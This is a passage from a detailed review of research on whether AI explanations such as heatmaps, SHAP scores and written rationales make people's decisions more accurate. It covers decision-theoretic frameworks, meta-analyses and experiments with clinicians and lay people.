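where *a* is an action, *s* the true state and u the utility function. The inner part picks the best action for one particular signal *v*, and the outer average runs over all the signals that might turn up. Without any signal, the reasoner can only choose the one action that is best on average and take it every time:

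R(∅) = max_a E[ u(*a*, *s*) ]

The value of the signal is the difference, R(*V*) − R(∅).

Now take 100 patients, 40 of whom have the disease. As before, a biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't, and forgoing the biopsy scores 0.5. Ordering a biopsy for everyone scores 0.40 on average, and ordering none scores 0.50, so the best fixed policy is to order none. Suppose that a signal becomes available that is right for 80 per cent of the patients in each group:

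| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Signal positive | 32 | 12 |
| Signal negative | 8 | 48 |

Of the 44 patients with a positive signal, 32 (73 per cent) have the disease, which is above the 50 per cent needed to justify a biopsy. Of the 56 with a negative signal, 8 (14 per cent) have it, so a biopsy is not justified for this group. Following the signal scores 32 × 1 + 12 × 0 + 56 × 0.5 = 60 points for the 100 patients, or 0.60 each. The signal is therefore worth 0.10 per patient.

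A reasoner that knew the true state of every patient would score 0.70. But that standard would be unfair to a physician, because she could use the signal perfectly and still miss 8 sick patients and send 12 healthy ones to biopsy.

Suppose physicians who have the signal score 0.54 without an explanation and 0.56 with one. Using the signal can raise a score by at most 0.10, so the explanation's gain of 0.02 is a fifth of the maximum, even though it is small in absolute terms.

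### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities, two of which researchers can estimate without showing the explanation to anyone.

The theoretical value is R(*X*) − R(∅), where *X* is the model's input. In the biopsy example, it is 0.10. The definition leaves out the explanation because a heatmap adds no information to the X-ray, so the value of the X-ray limits how much the heatmap can help. If the theoretical value is tiny, the task is poorly suited to testing explanations.

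The human-complementary value accounts for what people already know. It is R(*H* and *X*) − R(*H*), where *H* is the decision or prediction that people make themselves. This is the ideal reasoner's score when it sees both the human decisions and the input, minus its score when it sees only the decisions. Suppose the physicians, without an explanation, order biopsies for 80 per cent of the sick patients and 40 per cent of the healthy ones, which gives their score of 0.54. An ideal reasoner who saw only those decisions could do no better than follow them. If the physicians know nothing beyond the signal, adding the signal raises the score to 0.60, so the human-complementary value is 0.06. By this measure, the explanation achieved a third of the possible gain.

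The behavioural value is the change in people's actual scores when they get the explanation, with everything else the same. In the example it is 0.02. It is the only one of the three values that requires an experiment with users, and the only one that can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretical value. If physicians scored 0.45 without the explanation, which is worse than the best fixed policy, and 0.57 with it, their gain of 0.12 would be larger than the 0.10 an ideal reasoner would gain from the signal.

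The difference between theoretical and human-complementary value can be large. In a house-price example, Guo and colleagues found that knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material cut the ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points. When the reasoner already had people's guesses at the price, the same facts cut the error by only 9 points. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) draws the same distinction for whole AI systems, between a system's value by itself and the value it adds to what a person knows. For an expert, the added value can be close to zero, and a system can become more accurate without helping her if it improves only at things she could already see.

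Guo and colleagues also estimated the theoretical value from real chest X-rays. They got about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score available without looking at any X-ray, which leaves a respectable amount of room for an explanation to improve decisions. They had to make several substitutions, though. The "disease" was cardiac dysfunction, which they inferred from two blood tests. The records contained no biopsy decisions, so they used a set of rules to derive the physicians' choices from written radiology reports. The theoretical value doesn't depend on those derived choices, but any estimate of what the X-rays could add to physicians' own judgement does.

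### Why the ideal reasoner ignores the heatmap

Proposition 1 in Guo and colleagues' paper states that an explanation computed from the input and the output has no value at all to the ideal reasoner. Call the input *x*, the output *ŷ* and the explanation *z*. If a fixed procedure produces *z* from *x* and *ŷ*, then anyone who has *x* and *ŷ* could in principle work out *z*. Seeing it leaves the probability of disease unchanged:

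p(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = p(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*)

Because the explanation doesn't change the probabilities, it doesn't change the best action or the expected score. The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one signal from another without knowing the true state, the derived signal cannot be worth more than the original in any decision problem. Here, each signal can be derived from the other, because the program computes the explanation from the input and output, and discarding the explanation leaves the input and output. The input and output are therefore worth the same with or without the explanation.

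An ideal reasoner with the X-ray has no use for the network's risk score either, because the network computes the score from the X-ray. That doesn't mean risk scores can't help physicians, and the same argument about heatmaps doesn't show that heatmaps are useless. Jessica Hullman suggests in her blog post that this argument may be why some researchers think they are.

The proposition also requires the reasoner to see everything the model sees. If the network used a blood test result that the physician can't look up, an explanation that mentioned it would give her new information. In addition, the true state must be a fact about the patient. A developer auditing the network may instead want to know whether it relies on text markers, and an explanation computed from its weights can give her information that the X-ray and the score do not. The proposition therefore has little bearing on audits,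 to which Guo and colleagues also apply their framework.

For the physician, though, any gain must come from making up for some limit in how she uses the X-ray, and Guo and colleagues describe two. She may be misinformed because she gets only a blurred version of the information in the X-ray, and the heatmap may be easier to read than the X-ray itself. Or she may know the odds but choose inconsistently because she is short of time. In that case, a heatmap could help her judge whether to believe the score by comparing the highlighted region with where she would have looked and relying on the score more when the two agree.

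That comparison is a judgement of plausibility, so it helps only if plausible heatmaps tend to go with correct scores. It also requires her to know something about how X-rays relate to disease. Without any such knowledge, she can't judge whether a heatmap is sensible, and Guo and colleagues conclude that she could then benefit only from an explanation that directly stated how likely the output was to be right. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such probabilities as explanations.

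Accuracy gain measures how well an explanation compensates for the weaknesses of a particular group of people at a particular task. The same heatmap could help a tired junior doctor but not a specialist, and it might stop helping the junior doctor after a year of practice. A heatmap should also be compared with anything else that corrects the same weakness, such as a confidence score or a second look at the image.

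The room for such corrections varies by task. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed the judgements of 5,524 people who had tried to spot deepfake videos. The participants' unaided judgements contained about 15 per cent of the available information about which videos were fake, and a model's predictions contained about 65 per cent. After participants saw the predictions, their judgements contained about 30 per cent, less than half as much as the predictions themselves.

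### Highlighting what people don't know

Guo, Wu and colleagues also tested whether an explanation aimed at a specific human weakness does better than a general one. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revise each estimate after seeing a model's prediction. Four of the features were familiar, such as living area and the number of fireplaces. The researchers relabelled the other two, the year of remodelling and a quality rating, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales so that participants could barely interpret them.

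One model used all six features, and the other used only the four familiar ones. The researchers added noise to the six-feature model's inputs so that both were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 per cent. But the six-feature model was potentially more useful to people, because it used information they couldn't interpret.

Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw SHAP scores, which showed how many dollars each feature had added to or taken off the predicted price. A third group saw the SHAP scores with highlights on the features from which the model got information that people usually lacked. To find those features, the researchers had collected other people's unaided estimates beforehand. With the six-feature model, the average error fell from its unaided level by these amounts:

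| What people saw | Fall in error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 |
| Prediction and SHAP | 5.88 |
| Prediction, SHAP and highlights | 6.94 |

SHAP added nothing over AI-only support, but a developer who compared the SHAP group with people alone could advertise an improvement of nearly 6 points. The highlights added about 1 point over AI-only support, apparently by showing people where the model had information they lacked. With the four-feature model, which had less information to add, the error fell by only 5.31 points when people saw the highlights.

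The experiment is a proof of concept, as Guo, Wu and colleagues say. They created the gap in people's knowledge by disguising two features, so they knew there was something to highlight. A hospital would have to find out what its physicians tend to miss, and the gap might be small or vary between physicians.

### Beer reviews and law school questions

Bansal and colleagues compared explanations with AI-only support in an experiment with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers picked items so that the model would be about as accurate as the participants, and it scored 84 per cent on the reviews and 65 per cent on the logic questions. This was meant to give the participants and the model the best chance of correcting each other's mistakes, and it also kept participants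 from doing well simply by copying the model.

Everyone who had the model's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. For the reviews, some also saw the words that LIME rated most important for the predicted answer, or for both possible answers. An adaptive version explained both answers only when the model's confidence was low. One of the researchers also picked out convincing phrases by hand to see whether better explanations would help. No automatic method could produce sensible explanations for the logic questions, so participants read short arguments based on a test preparation book.

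On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time. With the model's recommendation and confidence, they reached 89 per cent, which also beat the model alone. When the model's predicted answer also came with highlighted words, they reached 88 per cent. That is 6 points better than people alone but 1 point worse than people who saw only the recommendation and confidence, and the 1-point difference could be chance. No kind of explanation, including those written by hand, was significantly better than the recommendation and confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

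On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the averages. The explanations therefore increased over-reliance, which means following the system's output when it is wrong. On book reviews, the explanation helped when the model was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes there were easy to see. Participants also liked some explanations that didn't help them. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw the handmade adaptive highlights found the model's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence.

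Guo and colleagues re-analysed the data from the review tasks. They estimated how much an ideal reasoner could improve on people's own decisions by using the information that the explanations might help them extract, and found almost no room for improvement. If they are right, no explanation of this kind could have produced much of a gain, however good it was. The result would then reflect the task more than the explanations, and would be weaker evidence against explanations than many would take it to be.

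This is a fair point about the missing benefit, but the estimate is rather uncertain. An ideal reasoner that could recognise each review would know every answer, so Guo and colleagues had to group similar reviews and let it see only the group. Coarse groups may hide details that a careful reader would notice, and Bansal and colleagues had used only 50 reviews for each task. The re-analysis also doesn't explain the over-reliance. Having nothing to gain would explain why people did no better with explanations, but not why they did worse on the items the model got wrong.

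### When participants can't know the right decision

It is also hard to say when that behaviour is a mistake. If a forecast gives a high chance of rain and you take an umbrella, you have decided well even if the day stays dry. Likewise, someone who follows a model that is right nine times out of ten may be deciding well even when the model is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates two kinds of loss. One comes from following the model too often or too rarely overall, and the other from failing to tell which cases to follow it in. A physician who ought to follow the model in 80 per cent of cases might follow it in all of them, or in 80 per cent but choose the wrong ones. An explanation could reduce either kind of loss and increase the other.

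Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that many experiments can't show how well people decided. They say a researcher can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision in principle. Participants need to know the possible actions and states, how the researcher will score their decisions, and enough about the probabilities. Without this information, they have to guess what the task is, and some of their apparent errors may be reasonable answers to a different question.

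In one of their examples, participants use a model to decide whether to book flights that might be delayed. Those who see explanations follow wrong advice more often, and the researchers report that explanations cause over-reliance. But the participants weren't told how common delays were. They also couldn't work out the probability of a delay from the model's stated confidence, so even an ideal reasoner could not have found the best decision.

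Hullman and colleagues checked 46 published studies of AI-assisted decisions. Their criteria applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one of the conditions they compared. In 25 of the 39, the researchers used one scoring rule to pay participants and another to analyse their answers. Bansal and colleagues' experiment has a version of this problem. They analysed average accuracy, but paid participants in the review tasks 5 cents per correct answer plus a bonus of 50 cents for exceeding 90 per cent accuracy, or a dollar for exceeding 95. Someone just short of a threshold near the end had a reason to gamble, and the analysis doesn't account for this.

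When participants have enough information, researchers can ask why they still lost points. They may have started with a wrong estimate of how common the disease is, misread the display, drawn the wrong conclusion from it, or chosen a poor action given what they believed. An explanation that makes the display easier to read won't help a physician whose estimate of prevalence is wrong.

The criticism weakens claims about accuracy gains less than claims about bias. Hullman and colleagues accept that if a researcher assigns people at random and those with the AI's help are more accurate, the help caused the difference. The same holds for an explanation. But an underspecified experiment can't establish that the people without the explanation were deciding badly, or why the explanation helped. Without knowing why, researchers will find it hard to predict whether it will help anyone else.

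### Unknown states and disputed utilities

The framework works only where someone can eventually learn the true state, or where the score doesn't depend on it, as with a forgone biopsy. Guo and colleagues concede that some decisions have no useful track record. An investor choosing between start-ups that each aim to change an industry can't rely on past frequencies, because she is looking for one that breaks the pattern.

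The result also depends on the utility function. In the biopsy example, a patient has either a 73 per cent or a 14 per cent chance of disease, depending on the signal. If forgoing a biopsy scores 0.8 instead of 0.5, the physician should never order one, even at a 73 per cent chance. If forgoing it scores 0.1, she should always order one. In both cases she can ignore the signal, so its value falls from 0.10 to zero, although the patients and the X-rays are the same.

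Counting correct decisions is itself a choice about how to weigh errors, because it treats a missed disease and a needless biopsy as equally bad. Suppose an explanation leads physicians to order fewer biopsies, from 80 to 70 per cent of sick patients and from 40 to 20 per cent of healthy ones. Their accuracy rises from 68 to 76 per cent. If forgoing a biopsy scores 0.5, their average score also rises, from 0.54 to 0.58. But if it scores only 0.2, because missing the disease is much worse than a needless procedure, their average score falls from 0.408 to 0.400. The explanation would then have a negative behavioural value despite raising accuracy by 8 points.

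When people disagree about utilities, Guo and colleagues propose calculating a signal's value at every possible threshold for acting and taking the lowest value. The biopsy signal would fail this severe test because it is worthless at any threshold below 14 or above 73 per cent. The idea is more useful for comparing two signals. If one is worth at least as much as the other at every threshold, people can agree that it is better without agreeing on how bad it is to miss a disease.

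Values that the researcher left out of the utility function are harder to deal with. A commenter on Jessica Hullman's post imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it, and explains that the department mistreats women. Some students would enrol out of indignation. If an experiment scored them on later regret, the explanation would appear to have made their decisions worse. The commenter thought that the student should have the explanation anyway. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the researcher may have specified the decision problem wrongly, but added that most researchers studying explanations have trouble stating their goals even when the problem is suitable for optimisation.

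## Do explanations make people's decisions more accurate?

People who see a model's output with an explanation are on average slightly more accurate than people who see only the output, but the more careful studies leave it unclear whether the difference is real. The most direct evidence comes from a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) analysed 27 articles about tasks in which people choose between set options and can be right or wrong. Haag included only experiments that gave different kinds of support to different people, and excluded those in which people had to predict the model's output, so the results don't measure simulatability.

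### Half a standard deviation or a tenth of one

A gain of 3 points may be trivial on one task and impressive on another, so Haag converted every result to a standardised difference. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. If the scores of people classifying X-rays have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

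People who saw an AI's output and an explanation outperformed people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people who saw only the output by just 0.09. In the X-ray example, these differences would be 5.2 points and 0.9 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw both would do better than about 70 per cent of people working alone, but better than only about 54 per cent of people who saw just the output.

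For the comparison with AI-only support, the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 0.01 to 0.16. Even 0.16 would be only 1.6 points in the example, so explanations are unlikely to have a large average benefit. Most of the improvement over unaided decisions seems to come from the AI's output itself. Subtracting 0.09 from 0.52 wouldn't give the exact amount, because the two comparisons use partly different sets of studies.

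The estimated effect has changed little as more studies have appeared. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) analyzed only nine articles and found no statistically significant effect of explanations over AI predictions alone. Haag notes that their estimate was similarly small. Haag's result probably reached statistical significance because of the additional data, not because explanations had improved.

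Most of the experiments seem to have found similarly small effects, so the near-zero average does not appear to combine large benefits in some with large losses in others. Haag estimated that about half of the variation between results came from something other than chance, but leaving out the five most unusual of the 68 comparisons reduced this share to 15 per cent and barely changed the average, which became 0.10. A small effect within an experiment could still combine opposite effects on different cases, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where explanations helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong.

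A gain of 0.9 percentage points may still be worthwhile. In a screening programme with 100,000 patients, it would mean 900 more correct decisions. But Haag's measure doesn't include the time physicians would spend reading 100,000 explanations, and they might improve their accuracy more by spending that time looking at the X-rays.

### Weaker studies report larger gains

Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Some studies didn't say how the researchers had assigned people to groups, or whether the groups were similar at the start. Others excluded participants after assigning them, which can create a false gain if more of the weak performers are dropped from the group with explanations. The gains over AI-only support grew with the risk:

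| Risk of bias | Gain over AI-only support, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The gain of 0.05 in the low-risk studies is not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it if explanations had no effect. When Haag removed only the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell from 0.09 to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

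Only four studies had a high risk of bias, and something else about them may explain their larger gains. The pattern also doesn't hold in comparisons with people who had no support, where low-risk studies found a larger benefit (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37). Still, a sceptic has good reason to prefer 0.05 over 0.09 as an estimate of what explanations add. Haag's standard for low risk wasn't especially strict, since a study could meet it without publishing its analysis plan in advance.

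The gain over AI-only support did not differ significantly between the three kinds of explanation (p = 0.49). It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. Only the first of these is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that feature attributions work and counterfactuals don't, because the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21 and so includes 0.11.

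Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task. A counterfactual might help someone exploring how to change an outcome but distract someone who has to classify cases quickly. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis can't confirm it because Haag didn't measure how well each explanation suited its task. Haag also had to treat a bare output and an output with a confidence score as the same baseline, although the second is harder to improve on.

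### Are people with AI better than either alone?

Haag's comparison shows what an explanation adds, but not whether the person and the system together outperform the better of the two alone, which is called synergy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined that question using 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each effect size is one standardised difference, and an experiment that tests several groups or tasks can produce many.

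On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people alone outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI alone outperformed people.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same study, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI system with the same accuracy:

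| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system. The people classifying birds could apparently recognise many of the AI's mistakes. The people judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance on their own, and they often overruled a system more accurate than they were.

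Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in synergy, or in the gain over people alone, between experiments that included explanations and experiments that didn't. They concluded that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. That may be good advice, but this result supports it less strongly than Haag's does, because differences in task or skill between experiments could hide a benefit from explanations as easily as create a false one. Haag compared people within the same experiment, where everyone had the same task and AI system.

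### Explanations with and without feedback

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust what they saw. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers and recorded whether participants were told the right answer after each case (outcome feedback). In a typical study, participants had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the papers included a group that got feedback.

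Among the experiments with explanations, the results were very different with and without feedback:

| What participants had | Effect sizes | Synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The second interval includes zero, so it isn't clear that people with both explanations and feedback achieved synergy. There is stronger evidence that they did better than people with explanations alone (estimated difference 0.60, interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

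Explanations and feedback might work together. Suppose that a physician sees a heatmap for every patient and later learns whether the patient had the disease. She may notice that the risk score is usually wrong when the heatmap highlights the edge of the film, and learn to distrust the score in those cases. If she never learns the outcomes, she can only go by whether the heatmap looks sensible. Feedback could also give participants the probabilities that, as Hullman and colleagues complained, many experiments never provide.

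But the evidence is correlational. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. For example, they may have used tasks at which people were better than the AI. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, synergy was one standard deviation higher when people outperformed the AI than when the AI outperformed them, so such a difference in tasks could account for much of the 0.60.

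Berger and colleagues tried to rule this out by adding the other recorded features of the experiments to their analysis, one at a time. The direction of the result stayed the same in all 12 versions. That is reassuring, but several features together, or one that nobody recorded, could still explain the result. The 24 effect sizes for explanations combined with feedback come from at most 10 papers.

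They found some more direct evidence of learning in three studies that had published case-by-case data. Participants gradually came to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. A stronger test would randomly assign people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither. If explanations need feedback to work, the group with both should outperform the group with neither by more than the sum of the two separate effects.

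Even if the effect is real, hospitals may find it hard to reproduce. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly from delayed or noisy feedback. In the biopsy example, the physician also finds out whether the patient had the disease only if she orders the biopsy, so she could learn which heatmaps go with needless biopsies without ever learning which go with missed disease. A hospital could avoid this by training physicians on old cases with known outcomes.

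### Does generative AI change the result?

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) is a much larger meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text or images. AI agents find the papers, extract the numbers and update the results as new work appears. The analysis contained 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

The main results were similar to those from 2024. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Unlike in 2024, people gained more over working alone in experiments where the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002).

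This doesn't show that the explanations caused the larger gains. Each gain is measured against people working alone, so it includes the benefit of seeing the AI's output. Suppose the experiments with explanations mostly used a strong model that raised accuracy by 15 points, and those without mostly used a weak model that raised it by 5. The gains would be larger in the experiments with explanations even if the explanations had no effect on anyone's decisions.

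People gained more when the AI alone was better than they were, and also when they divided the work with it. Crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit online for small tasks, gained less than other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues examined each feature separately, so they can't tell whether experiments with explanations also had more of the other advantages. They also didn't correct for the number of comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one result arose by chance. They say these analyses are exploratory and don't establish causes.

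The gains over people alone may also be exaggerated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains. This pattern can appear when researchers publish small experiments only if they succeed.

The result is still a reason to test generative AI separately. Haag's meta-analysis covered feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals, and a fluent written rationale might have a different effect. Testing this requires randomly assigning people to see the same AI answer with or without its rationale.

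### Three experiments with medical specialists

Averages over many tasks may not hold in medicine, where users are highly trained and explanations can draw on that training. Three experiments tested specialists with AI support alone and with explanations added. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked medical geneticists to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. In 2024, Jin, Fatehi, Guo and Hamarneh asked neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) describe this last experiment in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies with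 clinicians.

| | Dermatologists | Neurosurgeons | Geneticists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 35 | 31 |
| Cases per person | 16 | 25 | 18 |
| Explanation | Visual features in words, with their location | Heatmap | Heatmap and scores for parts of the face |
| Design | Everyone saw the output first, then the output with the explanation | Everyone worked unaided, then with the output, then with the heatmap added | Random assignment to the output with or without the explanation |
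| Unaided accuracy | Not tested | 82.5% | Each person's own starting point |
| With AI-only support | 79.9% | 87.7% | 5.6 points above the start |
| With the explanation | 82.7% | 88.5% | 3.1 points above the start |

Only the dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with AI support alone. Their system had learned from images that other dermatologists had annotated, so it could name a feature that specialists use in diagnosis and show where it was. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, which is less than half of one extra correct answer per 16 images. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 did better with the explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

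The design makes it hard to attribute even this gain to the explanations. Everyone saw the same 16 images twice, always with explanations the second time. A second look might have helped without explanations, and no group took a second look with AI support alone. Chanda and colleagues reply that physicians are bad at recognising medical images they have seen before. But the evidence they cite is from radiology, and familiarity with the task could help even those who had forgotten the images.

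Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists' gaze also stopped more often when they had explanations. In cases where they agreed with the system, it stopped about 17 times per image with explanations and 14 without. The extra looking could be how the explanations helped, or there may have been more on the screen to look at.

The neurosurgeons also saw the heatmaps last, which should have favoured the explanation, but their accuracy rose by only 0.8 of a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Some of them did change their decisions after seeing the heatmaps, but 31 per cent of those changes were wrong. Ud Din and colleagues count this study among the 23 out of 34 that found a positive effect on decisions, citing the rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent. Most of that rise came from seeing the model's output, so their count is weaker evidence for the benefit of explanations than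 it seems.

The geneticists' experiment has the cleanest design, because each person was randomly assigned to one kind of support. It is also the smallest, with 18 people in the AI-only group and 13 in the group with explanations, so it could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. Sümer and colleagues deliberately chose photographs on which the AI was wrong about a third of the time, and they reported the two kinds of case separately:

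| Change in accuracy after seeing the AI's help | AI-only support | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| AI was wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |

The geneticists made their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, but many still changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The explanations did almost nothing to prevent this over-reliance.

The average gains depend on how often the AI was right. If it had been right 90 per cent of the time and the geneticists had reacted the same way, the gains would have been about 15 points with AI-only support and 11 with explanations, instead of 5.6 and 3.1. When researchers choose the AI's error rate, the average gain in their experiment may therefore be a poor forecast of the gain in a clinic.

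Explanations seem to have affected the geneticists' confidence more usefully than their diagnoses. With explanations, their confidence rose more when the AI was right and fell more when it was wrong than it did without them. In a clinic, a geneticist who felt less sure might order a genetic test before making a diagnosis. The experiment did not offer that option, so measured accuracy would not have reflected any such benefit.

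### Do some explanations suit clinicians better?

The only significant gain came from a system that named visual features in words, while the two systems that relied on heatmaps produced no measurable gain. This fits Jin, Li and Hamarneh's complaint that doctors must work out for themselves what a heatmap's highlighted region shows. Ud Din and colleagues argue that explanations based on medical concepts or similar cases are more promising than heatmaps.

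The evidence that explanations make people's decisions more accurate is thin. The order of the images could explain the dermatologists' result. Ud Din and colleagues' strongest study of example-based explanations had 118 participants, but they weren't medical experts, and the reported advantages were in outcomes such as trust and satisfaction. Two studies that found better decisions had only 10 and 16 participants. All 51 studies had a median of 10 clinicians, and only 8 had a low risk of bias. Haag's larger set of experiments showed no reliable difference between kinds of explanation, but it did not test medical concepts as a separate kind.

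More detailed explanations can also make people's decisions less accurate. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak in which 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest AI support, and they found the detailed explanations harder to understand.

In everyday practice, an explanation may have no effect because the physician pays little attention to the AI system as a whole. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Carlile and colleagues gave 45 emergency physicians an AI system for chest X-rays that included heatmaps. Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians did not change their diagnoses, although the model was highly accurate.

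### Dermatology for doctors and for everyone else

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested explanations in one experiment with 623 lay people and another with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the paper under a different title in August 2026. According to the Japanese-language site TechFeed, they randomly assigned each participant to one kind of support. All participants saw a prediction with a confidence score, and some also saw a heatmap, similar images or an explanation written by a large language model.

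The written explanations made lay people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, the explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4 per cent, more than the prediction alone did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 per cent with a written explanation and by 14.6 per cent with the prediction alone. The explanations also often made people more confident in wrong answers.

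Whether such an explanation helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. If the reported figures are percentage points, adding the explanation to the prediction lowers people's accuracy by a further 6.5 points when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the explanation would have to raise accuracy by more than 1.6 points over the prediction alone, on the cases the AI gets right, to help overall. If the AI is right half the time, the explanation would have to raise accuracy on those cases by more than 6.5 points.

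The physicians resisted wrong advice better. Their accuracy improved by 17.7 per cent with the written explanation and by 25.8 per cent with the prediction alone. The trade publication HospiMedica reported that clinicians performed best with only the prediction, but DHInsights notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The result therefore doesn't show that explanations harmed the physicians. The explanations may still have made a difference, because an experiment that can't distinguish a gap of 8 points from chance is unlikely to detect an effect as small as Haag's.

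With the written explanations, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better, much as the geneticists' confidence seems to have done. Orson Xu, the lead author, told MIT IMES, an institute for medical engineering and science, that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner." The explanations helped these physicians sense when they might be wrong but did not lead to more correct diagnoses.

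Xu and colleagues also found that both groups were less accurate on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. Asking people to commit to a diagnosis first may therefore reduce over-reliance, but the geneticists' lower accuracy shows that it doesn't eliminate it.

### What expertise and difficulty can explain

The contrast between physicians and lay people fits Guo, Ustun and Hullman's argument that someone with no knowledge of a subject can't tell a sensible explanation from a bad one. If an explanation says that a patch of skin has an irregular border, a physician can look for the border and decide whether it matters, while a lay person may see a vaguely uneven edge and trust the explanation for the rest.

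But the two groups also had different tasks. TechFeed reports that the lay people distinguished melanomas from moles, while the physicians chose among four other conditions, including eczema and a rash caused by Lyme disease. Some of the difference in their results may be due to the images or to the AI's explanations of them. A fairer test of expertise would give both groups the same cases.

Among specialists, more experience doesn't reliably mean a greater benefit from explanations. Chanda and colleagues found no link between dermatologists' years of experience and their gain from explanations. An earlier study by the same group found larger gains among those who more often used dermoscopy, the magnified examination of skin. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant, though it concerned AI support in general. Perhaps users need enough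 knowledge to recognise a bad reason, and experience beyond that makes little difference.

With AI support, the geneticists became more accurate on easy cases and less accurate on difficult ones. On photographs with obvious signs of a syndrome, their accuracy rose by about 14 points, with or without explanations. On photographs with subtle signs, it fell by 2.3 points without explanations and by 8.3 points with them. The geneticists presumably knew less about what to look for in the subtle cases, so they had less to check the AI against.

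Cases that are difficult for people are not always difficult for AI systems. According to HospiMedica, the AI in Xu and colleagues' experiments did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when an image had atypical features or contained something irrelevant. A physician reading X-rays would ideally defer to the network about a faint nodule and overrule it when a text marker has caused an error. A heatmap that highlighted the marker could help her distinguish these situations, but only if the network had relied on the marker.

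## Must an explanation be faithful in order to help?

An explanation can help people make more accurate decisions even if it is completely unfaithful. In one experiment, highlighting random words in hotel reviews made people better at spotting the fakes. In another, heatmaps computed from the model that made the predictions gave people no clear advantage.

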